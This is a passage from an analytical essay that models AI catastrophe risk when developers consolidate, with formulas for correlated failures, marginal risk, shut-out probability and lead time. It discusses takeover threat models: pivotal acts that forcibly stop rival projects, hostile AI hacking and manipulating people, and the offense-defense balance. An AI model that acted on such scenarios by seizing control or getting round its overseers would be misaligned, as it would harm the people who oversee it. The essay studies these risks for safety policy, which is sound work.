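If seven of the ten developers form a bloc that is no more careful than its members were, and three stay outside, four attempts remain. Under the Beta distribution, full consolidation would lower the risk from 26 to 10 percent, a gain of 16 percentage points, and the outsiders add back 9.4 of them. If failures were independent, the gain would be 55 points and the outsiders would add back 24. Correlation therefore reduces the risk that outsiders add back, but raises the share of the gain they erode from 44 to 59 percent.

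The share rises because the first few attempts carry most of the risk. Going from one attempt to four adds 9.4 points, while going from four to ten adds only 6.6 more, and the partial regime eliminates only those last six attempts. The order of recruitment also matters more. Persuading the first of the three outsiders to join lowers the total risk by 2.1 points, while persuading the last one lowers it by 4.5.

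A more careful bloc doesn't avoid this. If it halves its own risk whatever *p* turns out to be, three outsiders erode 64 percent of the benefit, compared with 43 percent when failures are independent. A single outsider erodes 35 percent, compared with 16 percent.

However, correlation doesn't always increase the erosion. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance of a flaw that makes every attempt end in catastrophe, and each developer also has an independent risk of about 5.3 percent, so that each attempt still has a 10 percent risk overall. With no gain in care, three outsiders now erode 39 percent of the benefit, slightly less than if all the risk were independent. The flaw is equally likely to cause a catastrophe with one attempt or ten, so the share eroded depends only on the independent risks, which are small and seldom overlap. In both versions consolidation reduces risk by less than the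 independent formula suggests, but whether outsiders erode a larger share of that reduction depends on what the developers have in common.

### The dispute over marginal risk

If other developers would probably fail anyway, a developer might argue that it can discount the danger of its own attempt. The risk it adds to what others already impose is its marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used the term for openly released models, comparing them with existing alternatives such as closed models. GovAI found in October 2025 that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks made some reference to marginal risk relative to competitors.

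Correlated failures make this discount look larger. In the Beta example, a tenth developer adds only 0.7 points to the total risk, compared with 3.9 points if failures were independent. But the same is true of each of the ten if the other nine are counted first, so a rule that permitted every attempt adding less than one point would permit all ten, and the total risk would be 26 percent.

The same thing happens in the earlier calculation from the comments on *Marginal risk is BS*, where the first system built decides the outcome. The third developer adds only 2.88 points of risk because it makes a difference only if the other two never build a system, which has a 4 percent chance (0.04 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.0288). Each of the three can say the same about itself. Together they would accept responsibility for 8.64 points of a total risk of 89.28, and no developer would accept responsibility for the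 remaining 80.64.

The commenter who did the calculation agreed that it leaves out coordination. If all three developers held back, the risk would fall by the full 89 points. He added that it also leaves out how extra parties make it more likely that someone breaks an agreement. The essay's author replied that a developer facing such a high risk of extinction has a selfish reason not to start. That would make the situation a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do, rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. Developers in a stag hunt mainly need assurance that their rivals have stopped, which inspections could give them. Assurance only works if they believe the risk is that high, and a developer who thinks it is 2 percent may still want to race.

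GovAI compares the excuse to one from industrial disease cases. A worker has been employed at five asbestos mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer. Each company can say that its own precautions would have made no difference, but some courts would still hold every company liable.

GovAI also points out that if one model carries a 1 percent chance of a loss of control, two such models could double that chance. Doubling is about right if the models fail independently, but too high if they share the flaw. But GovAI worries that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies. A second failure could then make the first one worse, and none of the formulas here account for that.

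Anthropic, one of the companies GovAI examined, has since rewritten its policy and now defends the argument at more length. The version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July argues that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace. It defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that the company's own risks are relatively lower given the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems".

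Much of the dispute is about the word "unavoidably". Subtracting the other attempts is correct if they will happen whatever a developer does. But a consolidation regime is meant to make them avoidable, so a developer deciding whether to join one can't just assume they will happen. The policy does make the argument harder to use. When it plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. If the industry-wide risk is high, the company must also describe what it has done to push for regulation.

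Anthropic has also made some promises that depend on what its competitors do. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it will delay its most capable models until its precautions are at least as good as theirs. This is a small step towards coordination, although it applies only once those competitors are already careful.

Anthropic's chief executive offers a different defence, that a careful developer can reduce the total risk by taking part. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that other companies can adopt published safety techniques, and that they copy responsible practices to compete for staff. The other developers' risk would not have to fall by much. If nine of them each have an independent 10 percent risk, a tenth with the same risk leaves the total unchanged by getting each of the others down to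 8.9 percent. It is much harder to establish whether this happens. Amodei's evidence is that, in his experience, rivals became more interested in a practice after job candidates told them it was why they had chosen Anthropic. He also concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, which could raise everyone's risk.

### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

Nobody can measure how correlated critical attempts are before they happen, so researchers have instead measured how often models from different developers make the same mistakes on ordinary tasks.

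Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, given to 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected from random choice. Having the same developer was associated with only about two percentage points more agreement, so most of the agreement can't come from companies reusing their own work. More accurate models agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies. This finding is the more worrying one for critical attempts, because the most capable models would make them.

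Kim and colleagues also simulated firms that use these models to screen job applicants, with each firm interviewing the top quarter. If twenty firms chose at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes the same problem, in which an applicant who tries several firms may in effect get only one try.

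Forecasts are even more alike. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had correlations between 0.74 and 0.82, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell together perfectly. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. These numbers can't be used directly in the Beta model, because its correlation of 0.5 is between catastrophes, not the sizes of forecasting errors.

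A closer analogue comes from software engineering, where people have long tried to make programs reliable by having several teams write them independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-defence program and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), using AI agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the resulting programs on a million random inputs. At least two programs failed on 429 of those inputs, compared with the 115 expected under independence.

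Using agents from different companies did not prevent shared failures. Among the 158 pairs of programs from different agents in which both programs made errors, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of the agents had made the same geometrical mistake. They computed the circle passing through three points when the task needed the smallest circle containing them, which is sometimes a different circle. Yet 27 of the 48 programs made no errors, and Ron and colleagues found that a majority vote among three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. These results are closer to a shared but moderate *p* than to the extreme case in which everyone fails together.

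Nogueira, Pattabiraman and Vieira (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, reached a similar result with twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models were more varied than programs from the same model, but they still failed on the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Models might fail together because their developers copied each other or because some tasks are hard for any model. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, tried to separate these explanations using nearly 28,000 test items. The median agreement between models, adjusted for chance, was 0.498. After a further adjustment for item difficulty, the median remaining correlation was −0.018, practically zero. Groups of models that failed together also barely matched the companies that made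 them.

Copying and a problem that is equally hard for everyone both produce joint failures, so it makes no difference to total risk which one is the cause, but it does matter for policy. If the cause were copying, a regime could ask its members to develop different methods and compare them before making an attempt. If the cause is difficulty, more variety will help less and the bloc needs time to solve the problem.

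Ordinary test items may also understate how strongly failures coincide under pressure. When Zinner gave the models severely conflicting instructions, joint failures became about 4.3 times as frequent. He does not present that figure as typical of normal use, but a critical attempt would also fall outside normal use.

### Shared and separate causes

The most obvious shared cause of failure is the use of the same alignment technique. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a default part of many developers' training. RLHF trains a model towards answers that people rate highly, so it depends on the raters being able to recognise good work. If they can't do so once a system is much more capable than they are, every developer relying on RLHF has the same problem.

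Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven conditions under which they might fail. They tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions, though they also differ to a notable degree. Their analysis is theoretical, so it can suggest where failures would overlap but not how often. Developers also seem to have the same gaps. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that measures against loss of control were vastly underdeveloped and that companies typically described open research directions instead.

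Overlapping techniques also make each attempt more dangerous. Dung and Mai imagine a developer that protects its system with ten techniques, any one of which is enough to prevent a disaster. Each has a 10 percent chance of failing. If the techniques fail independently, the chance that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10 percent. Correlation within a developer's own defences thus raises *p*. Correlation between developers lowers the total risk for a given *p*, and the Beta example includes only this second effect because it holds the average *p* at 10 percent. A modeller who learned that all known techniques have the same weakness should raise the average as well.

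Distillation, or training one model on another's outputs, could also spread flaws. An outsider that caught up by distilling the bloc's models would probably copy some of their mistakes along with their abilities, but it would not automatically get the bloc's monitoring and access controls. Kim and colleagues found two models, one from Google and one from the company Writer, that gave the same answer on 99.9 percent of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two, so outside observers may not be able to tell which developers share flaws.

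Security, haste and testing differ more from one developer to another. One company's weak security might let a thief steal its weights, and another company might skip a test that its rivals run. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found that developers' safety frameworks differ in their risk thresholds, how often they require tests, and whether they commit to deleting a dangerous model's weights or only to pausing development. The independent formula is a better approximation for failures like these.

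How much each of these causes matters is part of the older disagreement about how hard alignment is. If Yudkowsky is right, the shared cause dominates. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends heavily on how carefully a developer trains its models, how well it can look inside them, and whether it will hold one back when something looks wrong. If he is right, developers' risks differ a lot and their failures are less correlated than in the Beta example.

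Even the separate causes of failure can become shared if developers make their precautions depend on one another's, as in the competitor clauses that GovAI examined. Failures would then be more correlated, but unlike in the Beta example, this would not lower the total risk, because one careless company could raise *p* for several others at once.

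## Whether the first success protects against later attempts

When alignment is equally hard for everyone, one outsider can undo the bloc's whole gain unless the bloc shares its solution or stops the outsider's attempt. The formulas so far count the full risk of an outsider's attempt even if it comes five years after the bloc's. By then, the bloc's system might have made the world much harder to harm, and the outsider would add risk only if its attempt could still cause a catastrophe.

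The shut-out probability, *c*, is the chance that a successful first system prevents or neutralises a later outsider's dangerous attempt. Preventing it means the outsider never builds or runs its system. Neutralising it means the system runs and goes wrong, but the world's defences keep the damage short of a catastrophe.

Suppose the bloc goes first, succeeds, and then has a separate chance *c* of stopping each outsider. An outsider causes a catastrophe only if it slips through and then fails, which has probability (1 − *c*)*r*. This gives

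survival = (1 − *q*) × (1 − (1 − *c*)*r*)^*m*

Alternatively, a single event might deal with all the outsiders at once, such as a treaty that every government enforces. The event happens with probability *c*, and then no outsider matters. Otherwise they all do:

survival = (1 − *q*) × [*c* + (1 − *c*)(1 − *r*)^*m*]

The table uses an illustration from earlier, a bloc with a 5 percent risk and three outsiders with 30 percent each.

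| Shut-out probability | Total risk if the bloc stops outsiders one by one | Total risk if one event stops them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 42% | 36% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 11% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |

When *c* is 0.5, an average of 1.5 attempts get through whether each attempt is decided separately or a single event decides them all. The chance that at least one gets through is 87.5 percent if they are decided separately, but 50 percent if a single event decides. The single event is safer because the attempts that get through tend to do so together.

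Protection also makes the bloc's own care matter more. A perfectly safe bloc would lower total catastrophe risk by only 1.7 percentage points with no protection, but by 4.6 points if it stops outsiders one by one with *c* at 0.9.

So a modeller who leaves *c* out in effect sets it to an extreme value. *Agreements Have a Clock* runs its simulation under two rules. Under the first, all danger ends when the first country finishes, and under the second, the follower carries on. After a two-year joint pause, the risk is 7 percent under the first rule and 79 percent under the second. The model provides no basis for deciding which rule is right.

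Both formulas also hold only if the bloc goes first. If one of the three outsiders goes first, the bloc does not yet have a system that could stop that attempt. Total risk is then 37 percent instead of 13 percent, even if *c* is 0.9 for the other two outsiders.

### Stopping other projects by force

The most direct protection is to prevent anyone else from building a critical system. Yudkowsky's example is to burn all GPUs, the chips that train AI. Writers on AI risk call this a pivotal act, a single intervention large enough to move humanity off a dangerous path. In a passage from *AGI Ruin* quoted in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky argues that no weak pivotal act exists, because an AI system able to stop every other project would be too powerful for weakness to keep it safe.

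If he is right, the bloc can't raise *c* without also raising *q*, but the trade could still be worth making. With three outsiders who each have a 30 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, a powerful system that stops each of them with probability 0.9 leaves a lower total risk than a weak system with a 5 percent risk and no protection, provided the powerful system's own risk is below 64 percent. If each outsider's risk is 10 percent, the limit falls to 29 percent. Yudkowsky puts the risk of a powerful system far above either limit, and the weak system adds risk without protecting against outsiders, so by his estimate the bloc should build neither.

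In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that the first group to succeed should not attack its rivals' hardware. He agrees that AGI could cause human extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after a safe first one, one of them will probably cause it. But he argues that a laboratory that plans such an attack has to hire people who are willing to sabotage other companies. They will find it hard to work with partners and, as the team grows, to trust each other. Once they have a powerful system, they will feel pressure to use it before anyone can stop them. Other laboratories will hear of the plan from departing staff and take more risks to build AGI first.

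In the model, this fear raises *r* before the plan can take effect. Suppose each of the three outsiders hurries in response, and its risk rises from 30 to 45 percent. If the bloc then stops each outsider with a probability of one half, total risk is 56 percent, compared with 42 percent if nobody had hurried. If the bloc never acts, the fear alone raises total risk from 67 to 84 percent. If the fear doubles each outsider's risk to 60 percent, total risk is no lower than it would have been without the plan, even when the bloc carries it out.

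Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example if an AGI has leaked onto the internet or an irresponsible country is building one unsafely, but he doesn't want AGI developers to be the ones who prepare to do it. He expects companies to develop surprising capabilities before they reach AGI, and thinks they could win support for regulation by demonstrating these to influential skeptics. On this view, enforcement is better left to a regime backed by governments than to a company acting alone, although an outside developer's government might fear the regime just as much.

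His second essay, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, sketches how many institutions could do the job together. Some would secure the internet, while others would build and install devices that use an electromagnetic pulse to shut down computers running rogue AI. Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounds less frightening only because it is vague. He argued that someone still has to monitor every computer in the world and decide what happens to countries that refuse. He said he had written about burning GPUs in order to be frank about how scary such measures are. Other commenters asked what would happen if the system raised a false alarm about a computer in China or Russia, and whether a superhuman hacker could break into the monitoring software.

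A commenter on *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* also pointed out that Critch never shows that joint action by the major governments would be easier than acting alone. Critch answered that the commenter considered only the act and ignored the harm done by planning it. Both points seem right. The harm Critch describes is a reason against the unilateral plan, but it doesn't make governments any more likely to agree, and neither of the 2026 agreements gives anyone the power to stop another developer's project.

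### Defending against systems that go wrong

A leader could instead leave other projects alone and make the world harder to harm. Another of Critch's commenters suggested that a safe AI could develop vaccines against new viruses, help rivals reach compromises, and shut down only systems that attack people, which would break far fewer norms than shutting down projects in advance. How much this raises *c* depends on whether defence can keep up with attack.

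The first success might not protect against later attempts, because some technologies may make destruction easier than protection even after every protective invention has been made. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Governments could not have kept the method secret or removed the materials from circulation, and some people would have used the bomb. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world gets much better at policing and at cooperation between states. He regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

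If AI is such a technology, *c* has to come from stopping attempts before they start. Bostrom describes an extreme version in which everybody wears a collar with cameras and microphones, and AI screens the recordings. This would cost about $140 per person a year, or less than 1 percent of world GDP in total. Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance. Much lighter monitoring would be enough for AI as long as a critical attempt needs a large data centre, because inspectors can watch chips instead of people.

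Attack doesn't always have the advantage, however, and the balance can change as both sides improve. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, model a search for software flaws. A system has *N* flaws, an attacker finds *A* of them, and a defender finds and fixes *D*, each at random. The attacker can use only the flaws that the defender missed, so the expected number is

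usable flaws = *A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

With ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. If each finds nine, the attacker can again expect 0.9, and if each finds all ten, zero. Better tools for both sides therefore help the attacker at first, because the two sides mostly find different flaws, and help the defender later, because few flaws are left to find.

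This suggests that *c* could be lowest when AI is good enough to find many flaws but not nearly all of them. It also means the bloc can use its lead for defense. If the defender has already found nine of the ten flaws when the attacker finds five, the attacker will have only half a usable flaw on average. Garfinkel and Dafoe also found that the defender benefits when both sides tend to discover the same flaws. The similarity between models that makes developers fail together would therefore help the defender here.

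The basic model assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the search. But companies constantly write new software, so the defender has to find flaws faster than programmers create them. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of attack. Garfinkel and Dafoe found a similar pattern for ground invasions, where a defender with enough troops can cover the whole border, but they doubt that it holds for missile defence.

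A hostile AI could also choose where to attack. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* argues that strong defences in other domains don't help if attack beats defence in any one domain that is sufficient for a takeover. The essay lists defences for biology, computer networks, information, physical infrastructure and the economy, and rates biology as strongly favouring attack at present. Suppose the defences in each of these five domains have an independent 90 percent chance of holding, and a failed system attacks all five. Then *c*, the chance that all the defences hold, is 0.9^5, or 59 percent. With three outsiders at 30 percent, total risk is 36 percent, nearly three times what it would be if *c* were 90 percent.

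### Whether the leader would act

A bloc that can stop an outsider might still decide not to. According to *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a defensive AI under human control has to obey the law, whereas a hostile one can steal money, hack servers and manipulate people. A private security company can do little outside its clients' systems. A police force has to wait for a crime and can act only on its own territory. An army or a secret service can act abroad, but risks starting a war.

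*c* therefore depends on the kind of outsider. Police could raid an illicit group inside a member country without causing an international crisis. A rival state's open programme breaks no law that the bloc can enforce, and its owners may be convinced that their system is safe. The bloc would need something close to an act of war to stop it without their consent. But such a programme is also the outsider most likely to make the first attempt.

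The first country to build atomic bombs delayed its main rival by a few years but did not stop it from building them too. In 1945 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Many of the scientists who had built them wanted international control of atomic energy, but by then they had little influence on policy. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. Bostrom notes that spies helped the Soviet effort, but that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. Since then, treaties and the difficulty of making the material for a bomb have helped keep the number of nuclear states down to nine.

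People may also be reluctant to let an AI system act for them. In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) gives a lack of human trust as one reason why good AGIs might fail to stop bad ones, along with limited resources and the advantages of attack. This distrust is reasonable when nobody can be sure that the first system is safe. But a leader that tightly restricts its system can offer less protection, and Byrnes suspects that the only workable defences may be extreme, such as forcibly preventing all AGIs or relying on a friendly one that people can't correct.

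It helps to separate willingness from ability. Let *w* be the chance that the leader acts at all and *s* the chance that it stops any particular outsider if it does. Then

survival = (1 − *q*) × [*w*(1 − (1 − *s*)*r*)^*m* + (1 − *w*)(1 − *r*)^*m*]

This formula reduces to the one for stopping outsiders one by one when *w* = 1, and to the one for a single event when *s* = 1. Suppose the leader has a 60 percent chance of acting (*w*) and, if it acts, a 90 percent chance of stopping each outsider (*s*). With the same three outsiders, total risk is 35 percent. Perfecting the technology would lower this to 30 percent, and so would raising the leader's willingness to act from 60 to 70 percent. A bloc that settled in advance who may authorise an intervention, and on what evidence, might gain as much as from years of work on better defences. By Critch's argument, it would have to do so without frightening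 outsiders into hurrying.

### Combining several measures

Strategists call the leading developer's position the deployment problem. If a developer close to very powerful AI goes too fast, it might cause a catastrophe, but if it goes too slowly, a less careful developer might get there first. Even if its own system is both powerful and safe, it still has to decide what to do about other developers.

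Several measures can together reduce the risk from later attempts. The leader can work on the safety of its own system, which lowers *q*. It can show other developers how a system becomes dangerous, which may persuade some to take more care and others to join. It can publish safety methods to help careful developers, while guarding its model weights so that thieves don't become new outsiders. Governments can watch for secret projects. Once a system is safe enough, the leader can use it for defence and further safety research.

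Sharing methods makes later attempts safer instead of stopping them, so it doesn't raise *c*. But each attempt adds risk according to the product (1 − *c*)*r*, so lowering *r* can substitute for raising *c*, and several moderately effective measures can together reduce risk as much as one that works almost perfectly. For example, if shared methods cut the three outsiders' risk from 30 to 10 percent each, total risk falls from 67 to 31 percent. If the bloc also has a 50 percent chance of stopping each attempt, the total is 19 percent, and if it recruits one of the three as well, the total is 14 percent. To reach 14 percent only by stopping attempts, the bloc would need a shut-out probability of 89 percent.

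Sharing safety methods also threatens nobody. *Agreements Have a Clock* illustrates how much sharing could help when there is no other protection. After the leader's longest safe pause, a follower that adopts half of the leader's safety progress cuts the total risk from 94 to 47 percent. But an outsider has to want the methods and be willing to pay for them. Even if safety added only a tenth to the cost of a system, some developers might skip it. It is also hard to publish everything that makes a system safe without revealing something about how to build it.

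A growing lead in capability could support all of these measures. A leader whose AI speeds up its own research might pull further ahead each month and use the added capability for defence. But safety work takes time and computing power, and the commenter who proposed defensive uses of AI conceded that less careful projects might therefore outpace a careful one. A lead is also not enough by itself, because an outsider's system can become capable of irreversible harm while it is still far behind the leader. Whether it then causes a catastrophe depends on how the leader has used its advantage.

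### Why waiting is not enough

If the first success gives no protection, a lag between attempts only delays the risk. Suppose *c* is zero and the three outsiders make their attempts two, four and six years after the bloc. Total risk is 5 percent after the bloc's attempt and rises to 34, 53 and 67 percent as the outsiders follow. If each of them took ten years longer, the total would still end at 67 percent. Bostrom makes the same point about caution in general, arguing that a careful first developer helps little if a rush of careless ones gets the same technology afterwards, unless something has stabilised the world in the meantime.

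The extra years are still valuable, both to the people who live through them and because *c* may rise. Bostrom recommends speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, so that the protection arrives before the danger or, failing that, soon after it. He also observes that a dangerous technology may need rare equipment and expertise for its first few years, so governments would have only a small group to watch during that time.

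But the group may not stay small if critical attempts get cheaper. To estimate how quickly it could grow, Shovelain and Turchin use the US wealth distribution, in which, by their figures, halving a price triples the number of people who can afford it. AI developers are companies and states, whose budgets aren't distributed like household wealth, so the factor of three is at best a rough guide. Still, the example shows how the number of outsiders could grow faster than the cost falls.

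The next table continues the illustration with more and more attempts by outsiders, each with a 30 percent risk.

| Attempts by outsiders | No protection | Bloc stops 90% of attempts, one by one | 90% chance of one event that stops all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 67% | 13% | 11% |
| 6 | 89% | 21% | 13% |
| 12 | 99% | 34% | 14% |
| 24 | over 99.9% | 54% | 14% |

The two kinds of protection are almost equally good with three outsiders but very different with 24. A bloc that stops nine attempts in ten will eventually let some through, so the total risk keeps rising towards 100 percent as attempts accumulate. To hold the total risk at 13 percent through 24 attempts, the bloc would have to stop 98.7 percent of them. If a single event does stop everyone, the risk stays below 15 percent however many developers appear later.

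Few real measures are that complete. A treaty would have to bind countries that had no AI industry when the others signed it, and a defence would have to work against systems that nobody had built. Shovelain and Turchin argue that a control system must cover the whole world, because any territory left out would attract the dangerous research. Enforcement by a bloc of only some countries is therefore more like the one-by-one case, and it has to keep improving as long as the number of capable outsiders grows.

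## When months of lead matter more than the number of outsiders

In every example so far, the bloc's risk is the same whether its nearest rival is one month or three years behind. But a bloc with a three-year lead could use that time to make its system safer. An outsider close enough to make the bloc hurry can therefore raise total risk even if it never builds anything.

The lead time, *L*, is the number of months the bloc can spend on safety work before an outsider could make its own critical attempt. The simplest assumption is that every month of this work removes the same proportion of the hazard that remains:

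*h* = *h*₀ × e^(−σ*L*)

Here *h* is the cumulative hazard of the bloc's own attempt, *h*₀ is that hazard with no lead, and σ (sigma) is the safety yield, the proportional rate per month at which work lowers *h*. The bloc's risk is *q* = 1 − e^(−*h*).

Suppose the bloc would have a 40 percent risk with no lead, and σ is 0.086 a month, so that its hazard halves about every eight months. (These figures, and any below without a named source, are illustrative.) Six months of lead would lower the risk to 26 percent, twelve months to 17 percent and 24 months to 6 percent. The first year of lead removes 23 percentage points and the second only 10.

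### The nearest outsider

Suppose everyone knows how far behind each outsider is, and a successful first system always stops later attempts, so that the shut-out probability *c* is 1. Three outsiders are 6, 12 and 24 months behind. The bloc can work on safety until just before the first of them is ready, which gives it six months and a total risk of 26 percent. The other two outsiders don't matter. If the bloc succeeds, its system stops them, and if it fails, the catastrophe has already happened. The risk would be the same with thirty more outsiders behind the first. (All this assumes that the bloc is safer than the nearest outsider by then. If it isn't, it would do better to let the outsider go first.)

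A regime that recruited the second and third outsiders would gain nothing here. If it recruited only the first, its lead would double to twelve months and the risk would fall to 17 percent. If two outsiders were each six months behind, the regime would have to recruit both to lengthen its lead.

Under Plan A, the nearest outsider might be a secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports the planners' estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. A secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly develop better AI systems. If every open programme has joined, the regime has roughly that decade to finish its safety work, which is one reason the plan aims to finish within a decade or two.

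When the first success gives only partial protection, the outsiders further back matter again. Suppose two outsiders are 6 and 12 months behind, each with a 30 percent risk, and the bloc has an even chance of stopping each one. The total risk is 47 percent. Recruiting the further one removes an attempt and lowers the total to 37 percent. Recruiting the nearer one also gives the bloc another six months, which lowers the total to 29 percent.

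### Waiting when nobody knows the lags

In practice the bloc would have to guess how far behind the outsiders are. A simple model has each outsider make its attempt at a random time, at a constant rate of μ (mu) per month, so its mean lag is 1/μ months. The first attempt settles the outcome, whoever makes it. This extends full shut-out to the outsiders, since an outsider that goes first and succeeds also ends the danger.

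With *m* outsiders, the chance that none of them has gone ahead after *t* months is e^(−*m*μ*t*). If the bloc plans to wait *t* months, then

risk = (1 − e^(−*m*μ*t*)) × *r* + e^(−*m*μ*t*) × *q*₀ × e^(−σ*t*)

The first term covers the cases where an outsider gets there first, and the second covers those where the bloc does. (To keep the algebra short, safety work here shrinks the bloc's probability of catastrophe, *q*₀, instead of its hazard. This makes little difference: after six months the bloc's risk is 24 percent instead of 26.)

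Each extra month makes the bloc's attempt safer but gives the outsiders another month in which to go first. Setting the derivative with respect to *t* to zero gives the wait with the lowest total risk:

*t** = (1/σ) × ln[(*m*μ + σ) × *q*₀ / (*m*μ × *r*)]

If the logarithm is negative, the bloc should go ahead at once. Waiting lowers the risk only if

σ × *q*₀ > *m*μ × (*r* − *q*₀)

The left side is the initial rate at which safety work lowers the bloc's risk. The right side is the rate at which outsiders go first, multiplied by how much more dangerous their attempts are than the bloc's.

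Suppose a bloc starts at a 40 percent risk, σ is still 0.086, and each outsider has a 60 percent risk. With one outsider at a mean lag of 24 months, the bloc should wait 8.3 months, and the total risk is 31 percent. With three such outsiders, it should wait only 1.4 months, and the total risk is 39 percent, barely lower than if it didn't wait. With five, it shouldn't wait at all.

| Outsiders | Mean lag of 12 months | Mean lag of 24 months | Mean lag of 72 months |
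|---|---|---|---|
| One | Wait 3.5 months, 37% risk | Wait 8.3 months, 31% risk | Wait 18.2 months, 20% risk |
| Three | Go at once, 40% risk | Wait 1.4 months, 39% risk | Wait 8.3 months, 31% risk |

Three outsiders with mean lags of 72 months create exactly the same risk as one with a mean lag of 24 months. The number of outsiders and their arrival rate appear in the formula only as the product *m*μ, so tripling every mean lag cancels tripling the number. The average time until the first outsider arrives is 1/(*m*μ), which is 24 months in both cases. Only the first outsider to arrive still matters, and the others raise the risk because any of them might be the first.

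These outsiders erode far more of the benefit than they did when the bloc's risk was fixed. Suppose that without a regime, some developer would immediately make an attempt that carried a 40 percent risk and settled the outcome. Under full consolidation, the bloc could wait as long as it liked, so its risk would approach zero. One outsider at a mean lag of 24 months raises the risk to 31 percent, eroding 79 percent of the benefit. A little over half of that 31 percent comes from the outsider going first. The rest comes from the bloc's own attempt, which it would have made later and more safely if nobody had been behind it.

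A constant arrival rate exaggerates the chance of a very early attempt. It gives an outsider with a mean lag of two years a 4 percent chance of making its attempt in the first month, even if everyone knows it has barely started. If instead no outsider can be ready within six months, and each then takes another 18 months on average, the mean lag is still 24 months, but the total risk is 24 percent with either one outsider or three. In both cases the bloc works for the six safe months and then goes ahead almost immediately. So the number of outsiders matters much less if the bloc can rule out an early attempt. Good intelligence about rivals (or inspections, if the rivals allow them) would reduce the risk in this model even if it didn't slow anybody down.

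If a bloc undercounts the outsiders, waiting can be worse than going at once. A bloc that thinks there is one outsider when there are three will wait 8.3 months, and the total risk will be 46 percent instead of 39. A bloc that underestimates its own starting risk will wait too little. Suppose there is only one outsider, but the bloc believes its starting risk is 20 percent when it is 40. It will wait about a week, and the total risk will be 39 percent instead of 31.

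The condition for waiting also shows that the case for hurrying depends heavily on *r* − *q*₀, the bloc's advantage in safety. If the bloc starts out exactly as dangerous as the outsiders, it loses nothing when one of them goes first, so it should always wait for a while. With one outsider at a mean lag of 24 months, the best wait is then 13 months, whether both risks are 10 percent or 95 percent. A developer therefore has a reason to rush to be first only if it thinks it is a good deal safer than its rivals. Someone who agrees with Yudkowsky that nearly every attempt would fail has no such reason.

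For the same reason, safer outsiders give the bloc more time. If the three outsiders at 24 months each had a risk of 40 percent instead of 60, the bloc should wait six months instead of 1.4, and the total risk would be 32 percent, almost as low as if two of the three were removed.

### Other reasons not to wait forever

Even a bloc with no outsiders would have some reason to go ahead eventually. According to Astral Codex Ten, the risk from AI falls during a delay, while the risks that AI might have prevented, such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, rise until the two are equal.

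The waiting formula covers this case too. Replace the outsiders with a background danger that strikes at a rate of *b* a month and is always fatal, so that *b* takes the place of *m*μ and *r* is 1. The bloc should go ahead once its own risk has fallen to

*b* / (*b* + σ)

If the background danger is 0.1 percent a year and σ is 0.086 a month, that threshold is about 0.1 percent. A bloc that starts at 40 percent takes nearly six years to reach it, with a total risk of 0.7 percent. Adding one outsider with a mean lag of 24 months shortens the best wait to eight months, so the background danger hardly affects the timing for a bloc with rivals.

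The threshold is higher for anyone who feels more threatened. A government that believed it had a 5 percent chance of being destroyed each year would, by the same formula, accept a 4.6 percent risk from its AI system. That is nearly fifty times the level that would be best for humanity as a whole, but the government might not consider it reckless.

### How many months one outsider is worth

A regime with limited bargaining power may have to choose between recruiting another outsider and gaining more time, for instance by guarding its model weights better. We can compare the two by their effect on cumulative hazard, at least when the outsider is so far behind that recruiting it wouldn't change the bloc's lead.

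Recruiting that outsider removes a hazard of

*g* = −ln(1 − (1 − *c*) × *r*)

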